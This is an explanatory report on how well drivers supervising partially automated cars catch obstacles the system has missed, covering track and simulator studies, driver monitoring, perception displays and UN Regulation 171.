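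The same research found that holes in soil stay warmer than the ground around them for most of the night, which let a thermal camera detect them from 45 per cent farther away. That would extend a detection distance of 14 metres to about 20 metres, which a car travelling at 100 km/h covers in 0.7 seconds.

The car's speed then determines how it can respond to a detection. Suppose it detects the hole from 15 metres away and reacts instantly. It steers firmly to one side and then back, with a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, so that it ends up pointing straight ahead.

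| Speed | Time before the hole | How far the car can move sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.8 s | 2.4 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.1 s | 0.9 m |
| 100 km/h | 0.5 s | 0.2 m |

A wheel heading for the middle of a hole 0.6 metres wide has to move about 0.4 metres sideways to miss it. The car can move that far in time at 50 km/h but not at 100 km/h, even though the detector and its score are the same. Waiting for several frames to confirm the hole would further reduce how far the car can move before reaching it.

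The small-obstacle benchmarks for debris have the same limitation. After marking the right pixels, a car still has to judge whether the object is hard and decide what to do, and it needs enough room to do it.

### Is it better to swerve or to hit it?

Hitting a pothole usually damages only a tyre, wheel or suspension part, though severe impacts can injure people. A sudden swerve can put the car in front of a truck or off the road. Suppose a crash from swerving is 1,000 times as harmful as hitting the hole, and half of the holes the software reports are real. Swerving is worthwhile only if it causes a crash less than once in 2,000 attempts. A car that first checks that the next lane is empty might meet that standard, but one that swerves without checking probably would not.

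For most potholes, it therefore makes sense to slow down and shift position within the lane. Braking hard as late as the last 15 metres would slow a car from 100 km/h only to about 83 km/h. It would also press the front of the car down, leaving the front suspension less room to absorb the blow.

Large debris justifies a stronger response, because it can throw a car into the air or damage its battery. The driver in California had enough time to change lanes without a sudden manoeuvre. At 76 mph, a firm lane change takes a little over two seconds and about 75 metres, and he had about 270 metres.

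When an obstacle appears late, the driver may have no good option. Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, described hitting a blown-out truck tyre in 2020 while driving a rented Model 3 on Autopilot. The truck ahead had just driven over it, and he had less than two seconds to react, with a ditch on his right and a car in the lane to his left. He braked and hit the tyre at reduced speed. Electrek reports a later repair estimate of roughly $10,000. Lambert did not know whether Autopilot had detected the tyre. The truck would have blocked the camera's view as well as his, so a longer following distance would have given both him and Autopilot more time.

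## How well do drivers catch a missed obstacle on their own?

Drivers catch most failures they expect, but many do not react in time when a failure surprises them. In one test-track study, after half an hour of mostly faultless driving by the car, 28 per cent of drivers hit an obstacle that the car did not respond to, and many of them were looking at it. Missed obstacles are hard to catch partly because a car that has missed an obstacle moves just like one that is about to brake for it.

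### The supervisor's dilemma

Suppose a driver sees a stopped car far ahead on a motorway. Until the usual braking point, the driver's car will hold its speed whether or not the system has detected the stopped car, so the driver can't tell from the car's motion if the system has missed it. The driver can brake early without knowing whether it is necessary, or wait to see whether the system brakes.

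A driver who waits for the system to brake uses up most of the available time. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared takes 150 metres, and emergency braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 56 metres. If the system doesn't start braking gently 150 metres from the obstacle and the driver waits, the car covers the next 94 metres in 3.1 seconds and reaches the last point where emergency braking can stop it in time.

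In those 3.1 seconds the driver has to notice that the car isn't slowing, conclude that it won't, and press the brake. If reacting takes two seconds, the driver can spend only 1.1 seconds unsure whether the car will brake. A driver who starts to brake four seconds after the usual point has 30 metres left and hits the stopped car at about 74 km/h.

The time left depends on how hard the system normally brakes. The table assumes a speed of 30 metres per second throughout.

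| Usual braking, m/s² | Distance at which it starts | Time left for a driver who waits | Time left after a two-second reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 m | 5.6 s | 3.6 s |
| 3 | 150 m | 3.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4 | 113 m | 1.9 s | None |
| 5 | 90 m | 1.1 s | None |

A system that brakes late and hard is more difficult to supervise than one that brakes early and gently, even if both detect the same obstacles.

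Drivers are tempted to wait for the system to brake because it nearly always does. Suppose a system misses one stopped car in 1,000, and starts braking within a second of the usual moment for 95 per cent of those it detects. If a second has passed since that moment without braking, the probability of a miss is still only about 2 per cent, and otherwise the system is just late. The driver should brake anyway, because an unnecessary takeover is much less harmful than a crash. But someone who has watched the car brake hundreds of times has learned to wait. A driver who always brakes early is safer but learns little about the system's limits, because they never find out what it would have done.

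### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested on a track whether drivers catch a missed obstacle. The participants were 106 Volvo employees who did not work on driving automation. Each supervised a Volvo XC90 that followed another car at up to 70 km/h, with special software that made its steering and speed control almost perfect. After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. The driver then had about three seconds before the Volvo reached it. The obstacle had also been briefly visible from a bend 14 seconds away.

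For 76 of the drivers, the Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. Of these drivers, 21 hit the obstacle and 55 avoided it. They had little time, but at 70 km/h, a driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked hard would have stopped about 5 metres short.

Some drivers still crashed after being told about the system's limits. Sixteen of the 76 read a short manual that stressed their responsibility to supervise, and five of them hit the bag. The other 60 had half an hour of training, in which they learned that the car does not detect objects on the road and saw how to avoid one by steering or braking. Sixteen of these 60 still hit the bag or the inflatable car.

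Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help either. Nine of the 30 trained drivers who had to do so crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to. These groups are too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

Most of the trained drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. They gave these ratings after the event, so some may have been trying to explain what they had just done. Still, several described the dilemma directly, including one who said they had been about to steer around the bag but held back because they believed the car would do it.

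Inattention also played a larger part than the phrase "eyes on threat" in the paper's subtitle suggests. Six of the 16 trained drivers who crashed glanced away from the road in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not crash. But in the group with the manual, all five drivers who crashed kept their eyes on the road throughout those seconds.

The track may have made drivers more passive than they would be in traffic. They knew they were in a study, a safety driver was on board, and both obstacles were soft. Two of the five drivers in the smaller group who hit the bag said they had chosen not to intervene. On the other hand, these drivers had only 30 minutes to build up trust, while an owner may have months.

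### Attention over a long drive

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, studied how attention changes during a single trip. Participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched the road for hazards. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they detected. Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018) reports that detections fell by 30 per cent between the beginning and the end of the drive.

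A follow-up study with 60 licensed drivers found a similar decline. Rice University's *Warning: automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports that drivers often failed to spot hazards the car had missed, and did worse the longer they rode. According to the technology site New Atlas, accuracy fell by 7 to 21 per cent over 40 minutes.

Patricia DeLucia, who worked on both studies, told New Atlas that drivers probably get used to the car doing the driving and become complacent. But participants in the first study rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful, which sounds more like fatigue. A break may help if the cause is fatigue, but it won't make a complacent driver more suspicious of the car.

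People also tire when they drive themselves, so a decline over time does not show how much of the problem comes from automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, another simulator study, compared the two. With the automation on, drivers made their first evasive manoeuvre later and came closer in time to a collision, but there was no consistent effect on how soon they first looked at a hazard. They seem to have looked at it in time but waited longer to act, as the supervisor's dilemma would predict.

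### Failures without a warning

Other researchers have switched the automation off, or made it steer badly, without telling the driver at the time. These drivers had no display of what the car perceived, unlike the participants in the study by Wang and colleagues.

Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) tested 30 people in a moving simulator for *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns* (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks). In each of two 12-minute drives along a motorway at 70 mph, the automation stopped working six times. Each time, the steering shifted by 0.2 degrees, so the car began to drift slightly. A symbol on the dashboard changed, but there was no alarm.

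The drivers eventually responded to every failure. In one of the two drives they also had to find upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen, and this made them take over later and leave their lane more often.

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, tested 20 people on simulated bends at about 18 mph. Each completed 192 trials of 15 seconds. In every trial the car began to steer slightly wrong, sometimes so slightly that it would not have left the road before the trial ended. Participants let the car leave the road in only 0.25 per cent of trials.

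Drivers also took about 0.64 seconds longer to react for each additional second they had before the car would leave the road. Variation between trials by the same person accounted for 61 per cent of the spread in timing, and differences between people for about 35 per cent. A driver who catches one failure promptly may therefore be slow to catch the next, so a carmaker couldn't solve the problem just by restricting the system to good drivers.

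Mole and colleagues then used their results to estimate what would happen on real roads if a car stopped steering in a bend. The car would reach the edge of its lane in 1.6 seconds on a typical rural bend at 60 mph, or 2.7 seconds on a motorway bend at 70 mph. If surprise delayed drivers by one more second, the car would leave its lane in more than 75 per cent of such failures. That extra second comes from research on takeovers that the car had requested, so the 75 per cent figure is an untested projection.

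Drivers also did badly in a test of a similar failure, reported in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*. 32 drivers were using a simulated Level 2 system when it reached its limit in a bend, and all of them ended up in the oncoming lane. They took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to steer, partly because they first had to put their hands on the wheel. Reactions that fast would leave 1.4 to 1.9 of the 3.1 seconds in the braking example, but these drivers could see that something was wrong because the car was going off course.

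Braking experiments match a missed obstacle more closely. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2020) studied silent failures of adaptive cruise control. According to Mole and colleagues' summary, drivers took longer to brake than when driving manually, and longer still when the failure was less urgent.

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues reproduced this delay with each of two models. Both assume that a driver brakes after accumulating enough evidence of a collision, mainly from how quickly the vehicle ahead grows in the field of view. In one model, drivers who are supervising automation accumulate this evidence more slowly. In the other, they count only the growth beyond what they would expect to see before their own car brakes automatically. The second model formalizes the supervisor's dilemma, but we can't tell from the experiment whether drivers reason this way, because both models reproduce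 the delay.

### The motorcyclist the car did not avoid

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) simulated a missed road user. Twenty-four drivers aged 23 to 36 wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at 50 km/h. Once in each of eight automated trials, the car steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected the motorcycle. The researchers had warned the drivers that the system might misdetect objects and cause a collision. The drivers could steer but could not control the speed.

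In half of these trials, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel continuously. In the other half, the automation steered alone until the driver turned the wheel. Drivers reacted much sooner when they shared the steering, by 1.33 standard deviations. Some of this difference may exist only because the researchers defined the moment of reaction differently for the two kinds of steering. But shared steering also increased the time to collision by 0.35 standard deviations, which suggests a real though smaller benefit.

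Drivers also felt more in control in trials where they reacted later, contrary to the researchers' expectations. If this holds up in larger studies, drivers' sense of control would be a poor guide to how well they are supervising. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary because they studied only a small group of young people from one university.

### Why do some drivers do so much better?

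The results range from almost perfect to more than a quarter of drivers crashing. Warnings alone can't explain this range, because the drivers who did badly on the test track had also received a warning.

| Experiment | What drivers knew | Failures per driver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole and colleagues | They had to keep the car on the road and had practised taking over | 192, one per trial | Car left the road in 0.25% of trials |
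| Louw and colleagues | The automation would fail without warning | 12 in about 24 minutes | Drivers eventually responded to every failure |
| Victor and colleagues, trained group | The car did not detect objects on the road | 1, after 30 minutes | 16 of 60 drivers hit the obstacle |

How often the system fails probably matters more. A driver who dealt with a failure two minutes ago has reason to expect another, but a single earlier failure may not be enough. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted slowly into the next lane for each of the 16 test-track drivers who had only read the manual. Six of them did nothing, and 15 minutes later five of the 16 hit the bag. The car had eventually steered back by itself, so the drivers who waited may have learned to expect it to correct its own mistakes.

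How well drivers catch a failure also depends on its type. When a car drifts out of its lane, the driver can see that something is wrong. After missing a stopped vehicle, however, the car stays in its lane at a steady speed, and the driver has to notice that it is not slowing down. The good results for lane-keeping failures are therefore weak evidence of how drivers would cope with a missed obstacle.

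Drivers do better when they can tell in advance where the system will fail. In *Driver Gaze Behaviour* (DeGuzman, 2019), 16 people trained to recognise predictable failures put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner in those cases than when the failure was unpredictable. Some missed obstacles are predictable. Ford's cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles above about 62 mph, and a driver who knew this could brake for every one. Others, such as a steel ramp on the road, are much harder to prepare for.

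Some evidence suggests that even distracted drivers can detect a hazard once they look up. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) gave people visual tasks of different lengths and then showed them a road scene. How long they had looked away did not affect how often or how quickly they detected an imminent hazard. But they only had to press a button when they saw one, and did not have to decide whether the car would deal with it. A driver who is still looking down at the critical moment also has no chance to detect the hazard.

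Experience with a particular car may also help, because owners can learn which junctions or lane markings it handles badly and take over before trouble starts. In MIT's 2019 study of Autopilot users in everyday driving, drivers appeared to intervene better than in most simulator experiments. But dangerous misses are rare, so a study of ordinary trips mostly records how drivers handle situations that are easier to anticipate.

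### What can attention monitoring correct?

A driver may respond late because they were looking elsewhere, because they looked at the obstacle without noticing it, or because they noticed it and trusted the car to act. A camera aimed at the driver's face is good at detecting only the first.

Looking away is a serious problem when nothing discourages it. Of the 30 drivers in the test-track study who had no attention reminders, 11 looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time. The longest period was 39.6 seconds, and one driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Louw and colleagues report that the safety driver in the Uber crash in Tempe was watching a show on a phone.

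Reminders reduced this inattention. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers who received reminders looked at the road 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for drivers who did not. In the first group to receive reminders, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. A person in the back seat triggered the reminders while watching a video of each driver's face, so these results do not depend on how well a camera system tracks a driver's gaze. However, all 21 drivers who hit the obstacle had been receiving reminders.

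Reminders can also come too late. In that group, a single glance away triggered one after 3.4 seconds, by which time a driver at motorway speed could have lost all 3.1 seconds in the braking example. Earlier alerts would help, but they would also annoy drivers who are glancing at something relevant. Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026) warns that a system that can't tell driving-related glances from others may still earn full points in Euro NCAP's tests for repeated glances by also counting glances at places drivers need to check. Such a system could alert people who are driving properly. Seeing Machines sells driver-monitoring technology and has an interest in stricter tests, but any system that measures only how long a driver looks away from the road ahead has this problem.

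Steering-wheel sensors reveal even less about attention. Before the Williston crash, Autopilot stayed on for minutes at a time without detecting the driver's hands. More frequent checks can become a chore that has little to do with watching the road. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, an interview study with users of Autopilot and similar systems, one driver described forgetting "to do the nudging" while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the system beeped and shut off. Another found it hard to get the car to detect their hands without accidentally switching Autopilot off.

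When a driver looks at an obstacle without noticing it, the camera records a gaze directed at the road and does not trigger an alert. This seems to have happened on the test track. Four of the five drivers in the smaller group who hit the bag said they had not noticed it before the car ahead swerved, although video showed them looking towards it when it was visible from the bend. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. Victor and colleagues thought it more likely that the drivers were paying attention but wrongly predicted what the car would do. The study can't establish which explanation is right, because the drivers described what they had perceived only afterwards.

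In principle, software could compare the driver's gaze with the objects the car has detected and alert the driver to any they have not looked at. This could help with an obstacle that the car has detected but will not brake for, but not with a missed obstacle, because the car has no record of it to compare with the driver's gaze.

Overtrust is even harder for a camera to detect. A driver who is waiting for the system to brake for a stopped car may be watching the car with both hands on the wheel, just like a driver who is about to intervene. Attention monitoring would classify both as attentive. Victor and colleagues concluded that carmakers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver, or design it so that the driver clearly understands that they are in charge and shares control at all times.

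Drivers in the motorcyclist experiment reacted faster with shared steering, which gives some support to the second option. The hands-on requirement on the test track did not help, perhaps because drivers were only holding the wheel while the car steered, not steering together with the car. But shared steering keeps drivers involved only in steering. If a stopped car blocks the lane and there is no room to go around it, the driver has to brake, and until then cruise control has been managing the speed for them.

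## How could a display of what the car perceives help the driver?

A perception display shows the vehicles, people and lanes the car has detected. If a trailer is on the road but missing from the display, the car has probably not detected it, and the driver can brake without waiting to see whether the car will. Some production cars already have such displays, though UN rules do not require them, and Tesla cautions in its manual that its display may be incomplete. A display also helps only if the driver looks at it in time and notices that something is missing.

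### Comparing two views of the road

The driver and the car's software tend to miss different things. A person who looks at the side of a trailer will normally recognise it, while software doesn't tire or glance at a phone. A display would let the driver compare what the car detects with what they see themselves. Without one, the driver has only the car's motion to judge by and faces the supervisor's dilemma.

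A display could help the driver tell sooner whether the car has missed an obstacle. At 30 metres per second, a driver who waits until the point where the car usually starts braking gently has 3.1 seconds left before the last chance to brake. If the display normally shows vehicles from 250 metres away, a driver who sees a stopped car ahead but an empty lane on the display has about 6.5 seconds.

The display could also give the driver better evidence of a miss than late braking does. With a system that misses one stopped car in 1,000, there was only about a 2 per cent chance that it had missed the car ahead if it still hadn't braked a second after the usual point. If the display leaves out one in 1,000 of the vehicles the system has detected, there is a 50 per cent chance that the system has missed a stopped car that isn't displayed. If the display leaves out one in 100, the chance falls to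 9 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that a display has to be almost complete before a vehicle's absence from it is strong evidence of a miss.

Comparing the display with the road can reveal an obstacle the car has missed, but the car may still not brake for a vehicle that appears on the display, as with Ford's rule for stationary vehicles at high speed.

The driver also has to see the obstacle first, because the display doesn't show objects the car has missed. The display can't alert someone looking at a phone, but it could help people like the test-track drivers who saw the obstacle and waited for the car to avoid it.

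### From a radar picture to boxes on the windscreen

*Detection of new in-path targets by drivers* (Stanton, Dunoyer and Leatherland, 2011) examined an early version of this idea in "Stop & Go" cruise control, which can bring a car to a complete stop. The researchers, two of whom worked at Jaguar Land Rover, compared three displays, including one that showed the radar's picture of the road. Drivers identified more changes with the radar display but had a higher workload. The system had detected these changes, so the result does not show that drivers would notice a vehicle the system missed.

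The US Federal Highway Administration compared three cruise-control displays in a simulator. One showed only whether cruise control was on, another also showed whether it was tracking a vehicle, and the third showed which vehicle. The third is the most useful for catching a miss, because a driver can see, for example, that the car is tracking a van in the next lane instead of the truck ahead.

Wang and colleagues state the proposal most directly, writing that one aim of their display is to show what the system detects "so drivers can notice perceptual misses". The display projects boxes with text labels onto the driver's view of the road, coloured red for vehicles and obstacles, blue for pedestrians, and yellow for signs and traffic lights. If the system misses a pedestrian, no box appears around them. Wang and colleagues note that earlier research on explaining a car's behaviour mostly assumed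 that its perception was correct.

Many other displays have a different purpose. Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, adjusted 16 features of a windscreen display for a Level 4 car, which needs no supervision. They chose settings that increased passengers' trust and sense of safety while keeping mental effort low. A good display for a Level 2 driver should reduce trust when the car misses something, so a display that people find reassuring could be a poor tool for supervision.

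### What production cars show

The simplest display is an icon that shows whether the system has detected a vehicle ahead. In the 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class, the icon is green when cruise control has detected one and grey when it has not. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) describes this display as typical of those from other carmakers. If a truck were stopped ahead, the driver could tell from a grey icon that the system had missed it. But the icon is also grey whenever the road is empty, so drivers often see it grey and have little reason to react.

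According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the Model Y's touchscreen shows the road and detected objects such as vehicles, pedestrians, kerbs and bicycles. It highlights the objects the system is currently prioritising, and the driver can enlarge the scene to fill the screen. When Full Self-Driving was still in limited beta testing, Tesla promoted an upgraded version of this scene as the "mind of car" view, InsideEVs reported.

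The name suggests more than Tesla claims in the manual. Tesla states that the scene "may not be a holistic representation" of what the system takes into account, and that the system uses camera data that may not appear on the screen. The car may therefore have detected an object that is missing from the scene. Tesla also tells drivers to watch the road and never to predict where the car will stop at an intersection. The manual's description of the scene does not suggest using it to look for missed objects. On a separate page of limitations, Tesla lists trailers, ramps and cargo protruding from vehicles among the rare objects that may require the driver to intervene.

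*All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, from the enthusiast site Not Tesla App, also says that the scene on the screen doesn't match the car's detections one to one, but that Tesla keeps the two close. It reports that since beta version 10.69.2, the screen has used a pile of debris to represent objects the software can't identify. This makes it more useful for the driver to compare the screen with the road, since a fallen crate can now appear even if it doesn't belong to a known class.

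Some carmakers also project information onto the windscreen. These head-up displays usually show the car's speed and navigation arrows, and a few mark the vehicle that cruise control is following. They show much less than the research displays that put a box around every detected object.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the conditions for approving driver-assistance systems in the EU and other places that apply it. Its introduction includes the principle that a system must give the driver enough information to supervise it, which was one of the principles Bocharov (2021) listed while the regulation was still in preparation.

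The detailed requirements are narrower. The system must tell the driver whether it is active or on standby, what manoeuvre it is performing or intends to perform, and when the driver has to do something. It must also report failures and limits it has detected. The requirements do not include reporting the objects the car has detected. A car that has missed a trailer could meet all of these requirements without telling the driver about the trailer, because it has not detected a failure to report.

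One rule requires the system to continuously display the speed limit it has determined, so a driver can compare it with the roadside sign, but no similar rule covers obstacles.

Carmakers must document any limit that the system cannot detect and explain to the approval authority why failing to detect it does not make the system unsafe. They must also give drivers free information about the system's limits and messages, in language a non-technical reader can understand.

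The rules on attention make a dashboard display awkward to use. UNECE does not count the dashboard or instrument panel as an area relevant to driving, so a driver checking a display there counts as looking away. Above 10 km/h, the car must prompt the driver to look back at the road within five seconds of the driver looking away. This allows short checks but would discourage a driver from studying a complicated scene.

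A first series of amendments covers manoeuvres that the system starts itself and lets some systems omit requests for the driver to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists further amendments as still under review in May 2026.

### A white trailer crosses the road

Imagine a car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a white trailer that is crossing its lane, as at Williston and Delray Beach. The cameras record the trailer, but the software does not detect it. A screen on the dashboard shows every object that the software reports. The display prevents a crash only if all of these things happen:

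1. The failure appears on the display. It does here, because the trailer is missing from the scene. But a displayed object or lane is no proof of good perception: the lane-keeping systems in *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) still reported a lane as detected in about half of the seconds when perception was degraded.
2. It appears early enough. A driver who reacts in two seconds needs 116 metres to stop, and a 1.5-second glance at the screen uses another 45. The check therefore has to start at least 161 metres from the trailer. If the screen normally shows trucks only from 120 metres, an empty lane at 161 metres tells the driver nothing.
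3. The driver looks at the screen during that time, after seeing the trailer on the road.
4. The driver notices that the trailer is not on the screen.
5. The driver understands that the car may not brake, and does not assume that the screen is slow or incomplete.
6. The driver brakes or steers at once, without waiting for the trailer to appear.

Only one of the drivers in the two Florida crashes had time to glance at a display. At Delray Beach, the driver had barely enough room to react and stop, even without checking a screen. At Williston, the truck was visible from about 230 metres away, and the car would have travelled about 184 metres during a glance, a two-second reaction and hard braking. The driver there could have checked a display and still stopped, but only by looking soon after the truck came into view.

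### How the chances multiply

Because every step has to succeed, the overall chance is lower than that of any single step. In this invented example, the failure appears on the display in time in 80 per cent of cases. In half of those cases the driver looks at the display at the right moment, and in half of those the driver notices the absence. Of the drivers who notice, 90 per cent understand it and act in time. The overall chance is:

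0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18

So in 18 of every 100 cases in which the car misses a trailer, the driver uses the display to catch the miss. Making the last step perfect would raise this only to 20, while increasing the share of drivers who look from 50 to 90 per cent would raise it to about 32. A designer therefore gains most by improving the steps that fail most often.

Some of the drivers in these 18 cases would have braked anyway, so the display prevents fewer than 18 crashes. If drivers without a display catch 70 of the 100 misses, and the display works equally well for all drivers, the gain is 30 per cent of the 18, or about five. The gain is smaller if the drivers who check the display are mostly those who would have braked without it. It is larger if the display mainly persuades drivers who are watching the obstacle and waiting for the car to act, but it can't exceed 18.

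Looking at the display can also cause crashes. If three of the 70 drivers who would have braked in time brake too late because they were looking at it, the net gain falls from about five to two. Counting how many drivers noticed a missing object would therefore overstate the benefit, so an experiment has to compare crashes with and without the display.

### Why an absence is hard to notice

Treisman and Souther (1985), in *Search Asymmetry*, showed that people find a shape with an added feature much faster than one that lacks it. Eight students searched cards with one, six or twelve circles, looking either for a circle with a short line through it among plain circles or for a plain circle among circles with lines. Both searches required them to tell the same two shapes apart.

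Each additional circle on the card added 4.0 milliseconds to the time needed to find the target when the target had the line, and 19.7 milliseconds when it was the plain circle. On cards with twelve circles, the students failed to report the plain circle 13.9 per cent of the time, while the error rate in every other condition was below 4 per cent.

Treisman and Souther's explanation is that a simple feature, such as a line, produces a signal wherever it appears in view, so a person can detect it without checking each circle. When every circle except one has a line, that signal is always there, so the person has to check the circles one by one to find the one without a line.

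A windscreen that puts boxes around detected vehicles creates a similar task, because the driver has to find the one vehicle without a box. But applying the laboratory result to cars is an inference. The extra search time is small, at about 0.2 seconds for twelve objects, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres. With a single trailer on an empty road, the driver has no other vehicles to search through. The errors are more worrying, because the students made them even though they knew exactly what to look for and half of the cards contained it, whereas a driver may go months without seeing a dangerous miss.

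Practice could make a missing box easier to spot. Treisman and Souther cite work in which long practice with the same targets taught people to find them without checking each item. *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception* notes that search also depends on what people expect to see, so to a driver who is used to seeing a box around every vehicle, one without a box might stand out. But drivers would rarely get to practise on real misses.

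A separate screen shows empty road where the missed trailer is. To notice the error, the driver has to remember the real scene, find the matching place on the screen and compare the two. The circle experiment did not test this.

In an IIHS study of the E-Class's display, eighty volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's position, and half of them first received a short introduction to the icons. Almost everyone understood when cruise control had detected another vehicle. But most people, with or without the introduction, struggled to understand what was happening when the vehicle ahead was initially out of range and had not been detected. IIHS asked people to interpret the display and did not measure how quickly they would brake, so the study is better evidence about whether people understand that the car has not detected a vehicle than about whether they would notice this in time.

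### Screen, windscreen, planned path or sound?

A screen has room for a detailed scene, but the driver has to look away from the road to use it. Projecting markers onto the windscreen mostly avoids this problem, because each marker appears over the detected vehicle and the driver does not have to match two scenes. The projection must be accurately aligned, since an error of one degree moves a box sideways by 1.7 metres for a car 100 metres away, enough to put the box partly beside the car it marks. Bright boxes may also draw attention away from the unmarked obstacle that the driver most needs to see. Wang and colleagues left out confidence scores and tried to avoid flicker because they were concerned about overloading the driver.

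A display of the car's planned path for the next few seconds can reveal a missed obstacle, because the driver can see the line run straight through a trailer, for example. The Model X version of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes a blue line that shows the car's path. Wang and colleagues draw a green line covering the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area that shows the car's safety margin for braking and steering. In their combined display, a missed pedestrian has no box, and the green line passes through them.

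How early the line reveals a missed obstacle depends on the car's speed. For a car holding its speed, the table compares the line's length with the distance from a stationary obstacle at which the car would have to start braking at 3 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Length of a 3-second path | Length of a 5-second path | Distance at which gentle braking starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 42 m | 69 m | 32 m |
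| 80 km/h | 67 m | 111 m | 82 m |
| 108 km/h | 90 m | 150 m | 150 m |
| 130 km/h | 108 m | 181 m | 217 m |

In town, the line reaches the obstacle before the car would normally brake. At 108 km/h, a five-second line reaches it just as the car would normally brake. A three-second line reaches it two seconds later, leaving the driver 1.1 seconds before emergency braking has to start. The line also has to show how far the car plans to travel. If it only traces the lane, it will run through a stopped truck even when the car is about to brake. Tesla's Model Y adds blue arrows in the lane when the car slows for traffic ahead, but if the car missed a truck, the driver would again have to notice that the arrows were absent.

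Sound can warn drivers while they keep their eyes on the road. *Virtual Windshields* (2014), a study of windscreen displays, notes that people react much faster to sounds than to visual signals. Its prototype played an artificial siren from the direction of an emergency vehicle that was broadcasting its position by radio. The siren could alert the driver to a vehicle that the cameras had missed, but only if that vehicle was transmitting.

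Other designs use sound to describe the car's state. Gang, Sibi and colleagues turned an automated car's perception into sound in *Don't Be Alarmed* (2018), cited in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (2026). *Psychoacoustic Sonification as User Interface for Human-Machine Interaction* (2019) proposes a continuous sound that changes when the car plans to turn, and suggests another could convey how confident the software is. Neither sound would reveal the white trailer if the car planned to go straight and the software was confident that the lane was empty.

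A car could instead play a tone for each object it detects in its lane, but the driver would have to notice a missing tone. *Sequential search asymmetry* reports that people are also slower to identify a sound that lacks a feature than one with an extra feature. Frequent tones would also be tiresome, and IIHS notes that drivers often find audible alerts annoying.

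## Have such displays helped drivers in experiments?

Some displays have helped. In one simulator experiment, drivers who could always see the car's planned path avoided a missed obstacle more often, and steered about a second earlier, than drivers who saw an arrow only when the path changed. The evidence for showing detected objects is weaker. In the most direct test, by Wang and colleagues, drivers who saw boxes around detected objects felt more aware of the situation, but there is no clear sign that they took over more often. Several displays also raised drivers' trust in the car, which could make them slower to step in.

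### Six hazards without a box

Wang and colleagues tested 48 drivers in a moving simulator. Each drove a loop through a virtual town and encountered six silent failures. The drivers were 23 to 42 years old and were already familiar with driver-assistance systems. Twelve had no display, twelve saw boxes around detected objects, twelve saw the planned path, and twelve saw both. Half of each group drove by day and half at night.

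In three of the failures, the hazard was in plain view: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, or roadworks ahead. In the other three, something hid the hazard at first, such as an advertising board or a parked car with a pedestrian behind it. The object display put no box around the hazard, the path display drew a line through it, and no alarm sounded. Drivers could not learn anything from a missing box while a pedestrian was still out of sight, so the object display was less useful in half of the events.

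The researchers had driven the route beforehand, and the simulator played back the recorded drive as if the car were driving itself. When a driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake by more than a tenth of its travel, the simulator paused and skipped the rest of the event. A takeover counted as a success if it came after the hazard, or the object hiding it, first became visible and before the collision, a window of about 10 seconds. Success did not require avoiding the pedestrian. A driver who braked out of caution on seeing the parked car would also count, even if they had noticed nothing on the display.

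Drivers took over in 85 per cent of the events, and the average lead time was 1.1 seconds. That was probably enough at the speeds in the experiment. The objects that hid the hazards came into view 50 to 70 metres away, and the car took 10 seconds to cover that distance, so it must have averaged only about 18 to 25 km/h. At 25 km/h, a driver who brakes hard 1.1 seconds before impact has nearly 8 metres left and needs about 3 to stop. At 108 km/h, the driver would have 33 metres left and need 56.

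### More awareness, more trust, but more takeovers?

After each event, drivers rated their situation awareness (their grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next) on a ten-item questionnaire. Drivers with the object display rated their awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display (95 per cent confidence interval 0.17 to 1.04), a moderate difference given that ratings across all drivers ranged from 2.3 to 7. Drivers who saw both objects and path rated theirs 0.45 points lower than those who saw objects alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that the combined display gave drivers too much to look at.

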